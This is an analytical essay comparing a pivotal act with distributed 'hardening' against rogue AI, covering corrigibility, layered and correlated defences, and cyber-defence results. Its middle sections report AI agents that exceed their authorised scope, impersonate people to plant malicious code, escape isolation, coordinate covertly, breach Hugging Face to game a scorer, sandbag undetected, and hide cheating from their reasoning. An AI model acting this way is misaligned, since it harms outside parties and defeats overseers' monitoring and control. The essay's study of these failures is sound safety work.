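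Contributions that look inadequate alone are sometimes enough together. Buterin tells a story set in 2042, in which a new virus reaches a city where most people rely on air filtering and ventilation. About 60% of people also follow simple advice to wear a mask when a portable air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Together, these measures are enough to make the outbreak shrink. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each patient would normally infect three others. Air filters that halve transmission would lower that number to 1.5, and masks and isolation that cut transmission by 40% would lower it to 1.8, so the outbreak would still grow with either measure alone. With both, each patient would infect only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would die out.

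Small contributions do not add up to safety when an attacker needs only one open route. Securing every computer on Earth would not stop somebody from releasing a biological virus by hand, so defenders have to cover each kind of catastrophic attack. Institutions also share weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. This is a clear case of distributed hardening, because thousands of institutions each have to make the change on their own systems. But a hospital that has repaired every flaw in its own programs and kept its old encryption may still be open to attack.

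AI companies' own security may be the most important weakness to fix. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's warning that if a company builds very powerful AI and then delays its use for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. After a theft, every other defender would face a stronger attacker, so it makes sense to start with the weaknesses that could undo everyone else's work.

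### The complaint about vagueness

Yudkowsky thinks that proposals like Critch's look less frightening than melting GPUs only because they leave out the frightening parts. In a comment on Critch's post, he asked what making the internet "way more secure" would mean, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face if they refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are, and he argued that nobody can tell whether another plan is less scary until someone makes it less vague.

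The complaint is a fair criticism of Critch's AI immune system. Critch set its details aside to discuss how people might create it, but it would need an authority able to shut down other people's computers, and much of the fear comes from that authority. The complaint barely applies to the hospital's repairs, where it is easy to say who gives each permission and what the AI may do with it.

Supporters of hardening can describe each job precisely, but they are much less precise about how many jobs would be enough, or how soon. Carlsmith says his own proposal is not an especially specific strategy. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI companies. He argues that most of their leaders know people do not want to hand the future over to AI, but offer agreeable words about democracy instead of another plan.

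A more specific plan for hardening would list the main routes to catastrophe, who should close each one, and by when. It would also have to specify what happens when an institution refuses. A hospital that ignores every warning can endanger others, because a rogue AI could use its computers to attack them. Buterin's liability rule would put financial pressure on the hospital. A government could also order it to install the repairs, which would take some coercion, though far less than destroying other people's chips.

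## How much alignment each plan demands

How much alignment a plan needs depends on how people use the AI as well as on how powerful it is. An engineer can work with an AI she only half trusts if she reads every repair it writes before installing it. Nobody could supervise chip-melting machines that way, because once they have spread through the open air, no one can check each step before they take it.

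| | Pivotal act | Hardening |
|---|---|---|
| How capable must the system be? | Able to invent technology that people could not invent in time | Good enough at one kind of work to help specialists a great deal |
| How much may it do before anyone checks? | Possibly the whole act | One step, such as writing a repair |
| Can people judge its output? | Only partly, since the plan rests on things they do not know | Usually, with a test, a proof or a second reader |
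| Can people undo an error? | Probably not | Usually, by removing a repair or ignoring an alert |
| Must it stay correctable? | Yes, while it holds more power than anyone who might correct it | Yes, but its owner can also disconnect the computer |

These are typical cases, and the difference between them can shrink depending on how each plan is carried out. The operators of a brain-scanning machine, another candidate for a pivotal act, could test one copied researcher before running fifty. A hospital that lets its AI install repairs without anyone reading them comes somewhat closer to needing the alignment that a pivotal act demands.

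Even a pivotal act doesn't require perfect alignment. Yudkowsky has said he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out the act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are far from meeting even this standard, mainly because they have to meet it the first time they run a system able to kill everyone. They can practise on weaker systems, but they can't attempt a pivotal act, such as burning the world's GPUs, a thousand times and correct the AI after each failure.

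In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argues that developers can prepare for it. They can reproduce alignment failures on a small scale and learn from them. He also expects them to train systems continuously as ability rises, so that no generation has to make a drastic leap, and to build large projects from smaller tasks that the AI has practised many times. This describes ordinary engineering well, but a pivotal act less so, because practising the parts does not test the whole plan in the real world.

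### A system that does one task and stops

People who favour a pivotal act usually want something more modest than an AI that runs the world according to its own idea of the good. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a genie, and he calls an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement a sovereign.

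A genie should be easier to make safe. Its builders may be able to leave out abilities its task doesn't require. It can ask its user what an order means if it notices that the order is ambiguous. Its builders also have less to explain, since telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients is hard, but probably not as hard as telling it everything that people value.

Most importantly, the task comes to an end. If more effort always improves the result a little, a powerful system always has a reason to gather more resources. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of ordering a system to paint every car on Earth pink. A safe system paints the cars and leaves everything else alone, but a badly designed one might fill the universe with pink cars.

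According to Arbital, building a genie instead of a sovereign reduces the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the discussion below the article, Yudkowsky warns that even an instruction to avoid side effects, if naively specified, could lead a powerful AI to reorganise the whole universe to minimise its impact.

In the same discussion, Christiano doubted that constant human orders add much safety. He imagined a genie that consults its user only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the user would say. He argued that most wrong predictions would do little harm, and that even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they won't order their own deaths. He also argued that a genie that has to ask about every longer-term decision would be at a great disadvantage, especially if its users needed advice from other AI systems before answering. Yudkowsky replied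 that an AI searching hard for proposals its user would approve might find a lethal one that the user would approve by mistake.

Both worries apply to hardening, but Yudkowsky's applies less. Reviewing every repair delays a hospital in the way Christiano describes. Yudkowsky's worry is more serious when the search is more powerful, and an AI choosing among ways to correct twenty lines of code has much less room to find a fatal proposal than one choosing among ways to disable the world's chips.

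A genie also has to let people stop it or change it, a property that alignment researchers call corrigibility. Yudkowsky thinks this conflicts with goal-directed reasoning itself, since an AI can't fetch the coffee, or do almost anything else, after someone has switched it off. He compares training an AI to accept correction with training a machine that understands arithmetic to believe that 222 plus 222 makes 555, which might work on familiar problems and fail on new ones. His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that accepts being shut down without trying to bring it about. Christiano replies that this failure is weak evidence, because the institute would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Other researchers propose making corrigibility the AI's only goal,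 so that no other goal conflicts with it.

In the pivotal act, the AI must still accept correction after it has disabled everyone else's chips, when nobody can force it to. The hospital also wants a system that accepts correction, but it depends on that much less, as long as the system has not copied itself to a computer outside the hospital's control.

### The strawberry task

Yudkowsky's test of the alignment skill required is to have an AI put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else.

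Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes technology far beyond today's, so only a very capable AI could do it. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else and then stops, its builders have shown that they can both direct it and limit it. A pivotal act needs the same combination, but the AI would build chip-melting machines or brain scanners instead of strawberries.

Some alignment researchers think the task measures the wrong thing. An AI that cared about people might well fail it, since nearly two people die every second and the AI would have to do nothing to help them after finishing the plate. Stopping may also be unnatural for any mind that learns as today's systems do. The habits of thought that led it to make one strawberry would probably lead it to make another, so "do nothing else" could be harder to instil than the alignment humanity needs to survive. One defender of the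 task answers that it closely resembles the most promising pivotal acts. On this reading, "nothing else" means only that the AI must not steer the wider world, and people could give it a room or a football stadium full of supplies.

The test suits this plan, though the critics may be right about alignment in general. The plan's backers want an AI that performs one decisive act and then leaves the future to people. An AI that cared too much to stop would be a sovereign, and everyone would depend on its values being right.

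Securing a hospital doesn't require an AI that can be trusted to copy a strawberry cell by cell and do nothing else. But each bounded job has a smaller version of the "and nothing else" condition. For example, an AI that looks for flaws in the hospital's software must not break into the supplier's computers because the answer is there.

### When checking is easier than inventing

Yudkowsky argues that no AI can produce a plan that would save the world and that people could safely check before carrying it out. Such a plan has to rely on things people don't know, so they can't work out everything it would do. Similarly, he says, someone in the thirteenth century could study a complete and correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody had discovered. A deceptive AI makes checking even harder, since it can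 choose the output most likely to pass inspection.

Christiano thinks this is probably wrong and certainly overconfident. He says that in practical research and development, checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every domain. A mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found, and an engineer can measure whether a new battery holds more charge.

The air conditioner example supports both of them. People in the thirteenth century could have switched it on, felt the cold, and confirmed that it worked without knowing why, but they couldn't have confirmed that it was harmless. Even modern engineers, who understood the machine well, used refrigerants for decades before anyone learned that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer.

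Christiano is right about most of the work in hardening. Each of the hospital's repairs comes with a test that shows whether the attack still works. Checking whether a repair hides a new weakness is harder, but the engineers can insist on short repairs and have a second AI, from another developer, look for hidden weaknesses. Health agencies can try a new diagnostic test on samples whose contents they already know. In each case people know what a successful result would be and can tolerate a failed trial.

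Yudkowsky is right about plans that can be fully tested only by carrying them out. Engineers could watch self-copying machines in a sealed chamber, but it would have no weather, wildlife or people trying to stop the machines. He is also right about plans that work by persuading people, because those judging the plan may be among the people the AI is trying to persuade.

Alignment research lies between these cases. Other laboratories can repeat an experiment in which a new training method makes a model more honest, but the result they most need is for a much more powerful model that nobody has built. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes between judging research by its output and by the process that produced it. He thinks AI systems could do a huge amount of experimental work to improve both kinds of judgement. The hard case is a scheming AI, which behaves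 well while hiding its own aims, because it might spoil the experiments meant to expose it.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Hardening relies on what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, where AI can help a great deal but no attempt to disempower humanity would have a real chance of success against the countermeasures in place.

This condition concerns what AI systems can do, whatever their aims, so modest alignment can be enough inside the sweet spot. A system with bad aims could still cause serious harm there, but people would survive it and could correct their mistake.

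Carlsmith calls the zone past the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AI systems there could disempower humanity, and people rely on them choosing not to. The danger is greater if one system could easily disempower humanity in many ways than if thousands would have to cooperate on a single difficult plan. Any AI that can disable the world's chips against everyone's resistance is probably deep inside this zone, so the pivotal act depends on the AI's motives in a way that hardening tries to avoid.

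There may be no sweet spot, because by the time AI can radically improve the world's defences, it may already be able to defeat them. Carlsmith notes that AI could even gain the power to take over first. Today's systems are evidence against the strongest version of this worry, at least for software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. People with such a system can do much more to secure their software, and it has not disempowered anyone. But Carlsmith points out that the sweet spot may differ between kinds of work. An AI good enough to repair software may be no use for solving alignment, which may require an AI that is too dangerous to use.

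Even if a sweet spot exists, it could pass too quickly to matter. If AI speeds up AI research, developers might cross it in months, while hospitals and power companies are still signing contracts. Carlsmith therefore suggests that if developers can slow down only to a limited extent, they have good reason to wait until the sweet spot to do it, when AI can do useful work in the extra time. He admits that people are right to doubt a company that races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment, and that practice at slowing down earlier might make it easier later.

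People may still be unable to get the useful work out of the systems. *AI for AI safety* describes three obstacles. People may fail to tell good safety work from bad. An AI may sabotage safety work in particular while doing other work well. Or the safety work may require giving the AI enough access to go rogue. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version objects that this list categorizes the worries people express, which may not match the real difficulties.

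When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately perform badly in an evaluation without being caught, so the ability to sabotage work is no longer purely theoretical. OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitors, so this does not show that it would hold back by choice. Still, it means that people might not be able to tell from a poor result on safety work whether the AI had tried.

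### Do 2026 systems stay within their assigned scope?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise that went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. Each agent had to break into the network and find a target, such as a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

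In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project. The agent posed as several invented people and pressured the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

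Mythos 5 strayed in nine of its 43 runs. Sol strayed in one of its 35, and both of its actions came from that run. The other five models did not stray in any of their 44 runs. Mythos 5's rate of about a fifth is a poor guide to how often it would stray elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that agent had left behind.

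AISI's own mistakes contributed. Some agents had faulty instructions that led them to believe they had to leave the exercise to finish it, although others went out of bounds with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. All this makes their behaviour easier to understand. But if a system stays within its scope only when someone has foreseen and forbidden every way out, it needs a barrier as well as instructions.

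Other cases came to light at about the same time. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation earlier in July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester announced further cases on the same day as AISI.

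After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a new test to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that without OpenAI's usual safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, so Astra received roughly one flag per 1,600 tasks.

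By contrast, AISI found in simulations in September that Astra attacked outside software projects without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI had again switched off OpenAI's filters, but this time no real person was at risk. According to Socket, the system card also describes independent evaluations in which Astra invented identities, and sometimes asked for permission but went ahead without receiving it.

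Both results can be correct. Astra may have learned to respect the kind of boundary in OpenAI's test without learning to respect boundaries in general. It is also more capable than Sol, so it may finish attacks that Sol would have failed to complete. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, rejects broad claims about alignment that rest on counts from everyday tasks, whether OpenAI or Anthropic makes them. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card, writing that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

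In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar failure. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October, AISI published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued its attack, and treated the episode as a failure of alignment, which tighter test conditions alone would not fix.

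Asking the AI what it did is a weak safeguard. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to reach a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning.

### Which jobs current systems can do

Current AI systems are modestly aligned only where something other than their own restraint limits what they do. This level of alignment is enough for several jobs in the hardening plan.

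Repairing code offline is the clearest case. If Astra's rate of serious flags carried over to a hospital group that gave it 1,600 tasks a month, the engineers would have to catch about one bad episode a month. They can do that if they read each repair and the AI cannot install anything. Isolating the machine matters even more when the AI attacks a test copy, because AISI's agents strayed during this sort of work. The engineers should keep the machine isolated even if the AI needs to download tools.

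Disease surveillance and warnings about suspicious messages are also suitable, since the AI only raises an alert and a person decides what to do. False alarms waste time but are easier to notice than missed ones, so the agency also has to check a sample of the cases in which the AI raised no alert. Using an AI to watch for rogue agents requires more caution. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public offers of help for others working on the same challenge, and a watcher that responded to such an offer would be worse than no watcher. The watcher should only be able to raise alerts, and people should test it with staged intrusions.

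In alignment research, current AI systems can run experiments that people repeat, but they should not decide whether a more powerful successor is safe.

No current AI system has shown that it can be trusted to install repairs that no person has read, to attack test systems while connected to the open internet, or to act against outside computers on its own judgement. A pivotal act would require all of these freedoms and many more. Even the bounded jobs will need stronger checks as models improve. AISI says that in several of its July cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person, and that a more capable agent would have required a technical barrier instead.

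## How each plan copes when a system fails

Any AI system will sometimes fail, and so will the people and tools that check it. How much harm a failure does depends on what else is in place to catch or contain it.

### Layers and side-by-side defences

Defences are layered when an attacker has to beat all of them. Before a rogue AI could run freely on other people's computers, five things might have to fail: the training that taught it not to try, the isolation of its machine, the monitor that reads its actions, the staff who respond to alarms, and the security of those computers. If each layer fails in 10% of attempts, independently of the others, all five fail together in an average of one attempt in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

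Now suppose a fifth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a flaw in software that every layer depends on. That cause defeats all five layers at once in 2% of attempts. The remaining failures are still independent and add almost nothing, so the total failure rate is about 2%, which is 2,000 times the earlier figure. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still fails 10% of the time.

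A sixth layer with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 2%. A much less reliable layer that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to safety research and argues that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails independently of the others to a more reliable one that fails along with them.

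Defences stand side by side when a breach of any one of them is enough to cause the disaster. If twenty laboratories store the same dangerous virus and each has a 99% chance of keeping it in, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82%. Cutting the risk of an escape from 18% to 1% would require each laboratory to be 99.95% reliable.

If shared causes made the laboratories only ever fail together, the chance of any escape would fall to 1%, which is an improvement if a single escape can start a pandemic. The same change could be harmful for twenty hospitals, because a region can cope with an 18% chance of losing one or two of them to an attack much more easily than with a 1% chance of losing all of them on the same day.

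These calculations assume that attacks arrive at random. A capable attacker looks for the shared weakness and targets it, so the true risk could be well above 2%.

### One careful attempt or many careless ones

With a pivotal act, the whole risk is that one system makes an irreversible error. If that system has a 10% chance of a catastrophic error, the world has a 10% chance of catastrophe. Its operators can add safeguards beforehand, such as trials and reviews, but these all examine the same plan, probably with the same developer's tools, and can't help once the act is under way.

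A single careful attempt can still be the safer choice. Suppose twenty careless developers each have a 1% chance of releasing an AI that will cause a catastrophe unless something stops it. If nothing would stop it, the world faces an 18% risk of catastrophe, so an act that stops all twenty developers is an improvement even if it carries a 10% risk itself. Yudkowsky thinks the careless developers are far more dangerous than this, which helps explain why he would accept such poor odds from a pivotal act.

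The advantage shrinks quickly if the act might not work. If it has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 60% chance of success and a 30% chance of failing harmlessly and leaving the twenty developers to carry on, the total risk is about 15%. The advantage also depends on there being only one attempt. If five companies act at about the same time because each decides that it is the careful one, the chance that at least one attempt ends in catastrophe is 41%.

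Hardening leaves the twenty developers alone and tries to contain whatever they release. Its risk depends heavily on whether its layers of defence fail together. In this example, which uses invented numbers, if all the layers fail together only 2% of the time, the overall risk is about 0.4%, much lower than the careful act's. If they fail together half the time, the risk is nearly 10%, about the same as the act's, and it recurs with every new generation of AI.

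### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public sets of results to measure how often models give the same wrong answer. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

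Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them.

Newer models have not escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses, which resembles having a second AI review the first one's repair. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

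n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the panel is worth its full number. If the judges always err together, ρ is 1 and the panel is worth one judge.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 each judged 91 to 93% of 400 pairs correctly. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have with unrelated errors. Adding five weaker models with public weights to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But variety did not guarantee better decisions, since the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

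Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail at once, which is the case that matters most for layered defences. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0 to 8.1%). A calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. Some of these problems may have been too hard for any of the models, but the result would still matter for defence, because an attack too subtle for any model to notice gets past all of them.

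AI models tend to fail on the same problems, so taking a vote among them helps less than one might hope. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Majority voting brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no combination beat the best single model. Using different models did make the programs' failures less alike, but changing the instructions made almost no difference. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions. The problem also appears in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between three models' errors on 568 questions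 at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A shared blind spot about Colombian law is weak evidence about whether models would go rogue together. The programming results are closer to the hospital's work. They suggest that the hospital benefits somewhat from having another developer's model review its repairs, but that two AI reviewers are much less useful than two independent ones.

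The AI systems in use are also less varied than the number of products suggests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents. Almost all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and only nine explicitly let users choose between providers. Twenty hospitals could therefore buy twenty different security products and still depend on one model. An outage, or an update that made the model less safe, would then affect all twenty. Staufer and colleagues suggest that this concentration could also help evaluators, who have only a handful of models to study closely.

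### The attack on Hugging Face

Many agents can also misbehave together, as OpenAI learned in July 2026. It had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test, with each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

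Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. The agents began looking for a way to deceive the scoring program. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part.

These 700 were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched. But among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Participation had been about 20% until one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face worked. A test that watches one agent at a time could miss this effect. Agents that were stuck and already looking for a way to cheat were the most likely to find the board, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to agents in general.

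The agents had much in common. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were probably all GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced the cheating. The agents also faced the same obstacle, as 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

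The agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they also shared the mistaken belief that OpenAI's scorer would check the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They could have submitted their answers days earlier for full marks, so their attack on another company was unnecessary.

The agents also influenced one another. One reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Others refused, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But the agents worked in parallel, so one agent's refusal did not stop the others. Hugging Face would have been protected only if every agent had held back.

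OpenAI's other layers also failed or were missing. The agents got around their machines' isolation. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI believes they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

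These failures were connected because one company, OpenAI, had trained the agents, built their isolation and decided which monitors to switch on. It also ran the tests without the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' systems use. OpenAI later found that including them can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. Its policy of testing models with reduced safeguards had therefore removed several layers of protection at once.

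The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July. The defence that finally worked was run by Hugging Face, a separate company with its own staff and its own reasons to act.

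METR's investigation also had a shared weakness, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of Sol had joined the attack. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had Sol do much of the reading. They noticed no case of Sol lying to them but could not rule it out, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

For hardening, the incident is mainly a warning about relying on copies of one model. Hundreds of hospitals that ran the same model on shared cloud services could have many of the same weaknesses as OpenAI's agents, even if each hospital had its own managers. The warning is more serious for a pivotal act. A developer would gain little protection by having copies of its AI check the plan, and if the AI were powerful enough to carry out the plan, outside companies might be unable to shut it out.

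### The Swiss cheese model and the single domain theorem

People who study accidents often picture layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. For powerful AI, the slices might be alignment tests before release, the security of particular targets, monitoring of AI systems in use, and tools that help officials decide quickly in a crisis. Suppose an AI with hidden aims passes its developer's tests and starts to copy itself into industrial control systems. A security team might still notice the odd traffic and shut the AI down.

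Some supporters of this approach also describe how it could fail, in what they call the single domain theorem. If an attacker can win in one domain of ability, such as hacking, biology or manipulation, and winning there is enough to take over the world, then the whole defence fails, however strong it is in other domains.

This is true, but mostly because the argument assumes its conclusion. It describes defences that stand side by side, so it depends on whether breaking through in one domain is enough for an attacker to succeed. Its proponents give the example of an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again. They treat this as a short path, but the AI has to beat computer security, a person's judgement and the controls on the weapon. These are three layers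 of defence, and holding any one of them stops the attack.

A virus that somebody releases by hand fits the theorem better, because secure computers would not stop it. Biology still has its own layers of defense, such as control over materials, early detection and clean indoor air, but they have to work without help from the other domains.

The theorem also assumes that an attacker either can or can't win, but defenders usually face a probability. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success through hacking, 1% through manipulation and 10% through biology, and any one of them is enough. The total risk is almost 12%. Perfect defences against hacking and manipulation would still leave 10%, while halving the biological risk alone would cut the total to about 7%. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to where defenders should work first than as a proof that hardening must fail.

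This argument gives a good reason to prefer stopping dangerous projects, since an AI that nobody builds cannot attack in any domain. But it also counts against a pivotal act, because one misaligned system is enough for that plan to fail.

### What real independence would take

Having another developer's AI check the hospital group's repairs may not be enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, because companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on or imitate the same models, and test against the same benchmarks. An input designed to fool one model may also fool others.

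The hospital should therefore measure how independent the two models are. Its engineers can plant known flaws in a set of repairs, have both models review the set, and count how often both miss the same flaw. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this kind of check. Some layers should not be language models. For example, one layer can be a test that runs the attack against the repaired program. The AI that wrote the repair should not also write the test, because one misunderstanding could spoil both. Even independent reviewers will all miss a vulnerable system if the managers leave it off the list.

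Permissions need the same separation. Agents with different jobs should have different passwords and machines, with no shared place where one can leave instructions for another. OpenAI now says it is building controls so that a break-in at one point does not by itself give access to the internet or its other networks. It is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That is worth doing, but every copy gets the same training, so if it fails it may fail in all of them. Institutions face an equivalent danger when one supplier can change the software in every hospital at once. Hospitals can reduce this danger by installing updates at different times, though those that wait are exposed for longer to the flaws that the updates fix.

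Overseers also have to be independent of both the AI and the people in a hurry to use it. Since the incident, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the relevant activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This should speed up the company's response, but the people who decide still work for the company. An outside overseer would need access to the records, the authority to stop the system, and tools that do not run on the model under investigation.

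People planning a pivotal act could use some of this independence before it begins. Models from several developers could examine the plan, and an outside body could hold a veto. Once the act has started, a veto works only if the AI still obeys it.

Variety can also leave some sites with weaker defences. If every hospital has to use a different model, some will get a worse one, and an attacker who needs only one way in will choose the weakest hospital. Every site should have the best defence available if a single breach would be catastrophic, as with the laboratories that store a dangerous virus, even if that means they all use the same one. But when the catastrophe would come from everything failing together, it is worth accepting somewhat weaker defences at some sites to keep them different.

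## What AI systems have done for cyber defence

Institutions have taken hardening furthest in software security. By late 2026, AI systems had produced tens of thousands of reports of suspected flaws in widely used software, and hundreds of organisations were working on repairs. Software security is therefore a good place to look for evidence that many bounded jobs can add up to a safer world.

A software flaw remains useful to attackers until someone has found it, confirmed that it is real, written a fix, released the fix, and installed it on the machines that run the software. The first four steps can be done once for everyone, but the fix has to be installed on every machine. AI has made finding flaws much faster, and it now helps a good deal with confirming them and writing fixes. Releasing and installing fixes still depend mostly on people.

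### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code and earned points for proving that a flaw was real and for quickly writing a patch that removed it.

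Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The final's totals combine seven systems, so a hospital that ran only one of them should expect to find fewer flaws.

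The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for such flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were for Java programs and none for C, an older language common in operating systems and industrial equipment. Computing and model fees for the final came to about $359,000, or roughly $152 for each success, such as a proven flaw or a working patch.

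DARPA then paid the finalists to work on software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Companies that run power, water and other essential services were harder to help. Theori, which placed third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted the help but could not get internal approval. Many also run customised equipment that they struggle to test patches on, or may not be able to patch at all.

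### More reports than repairs

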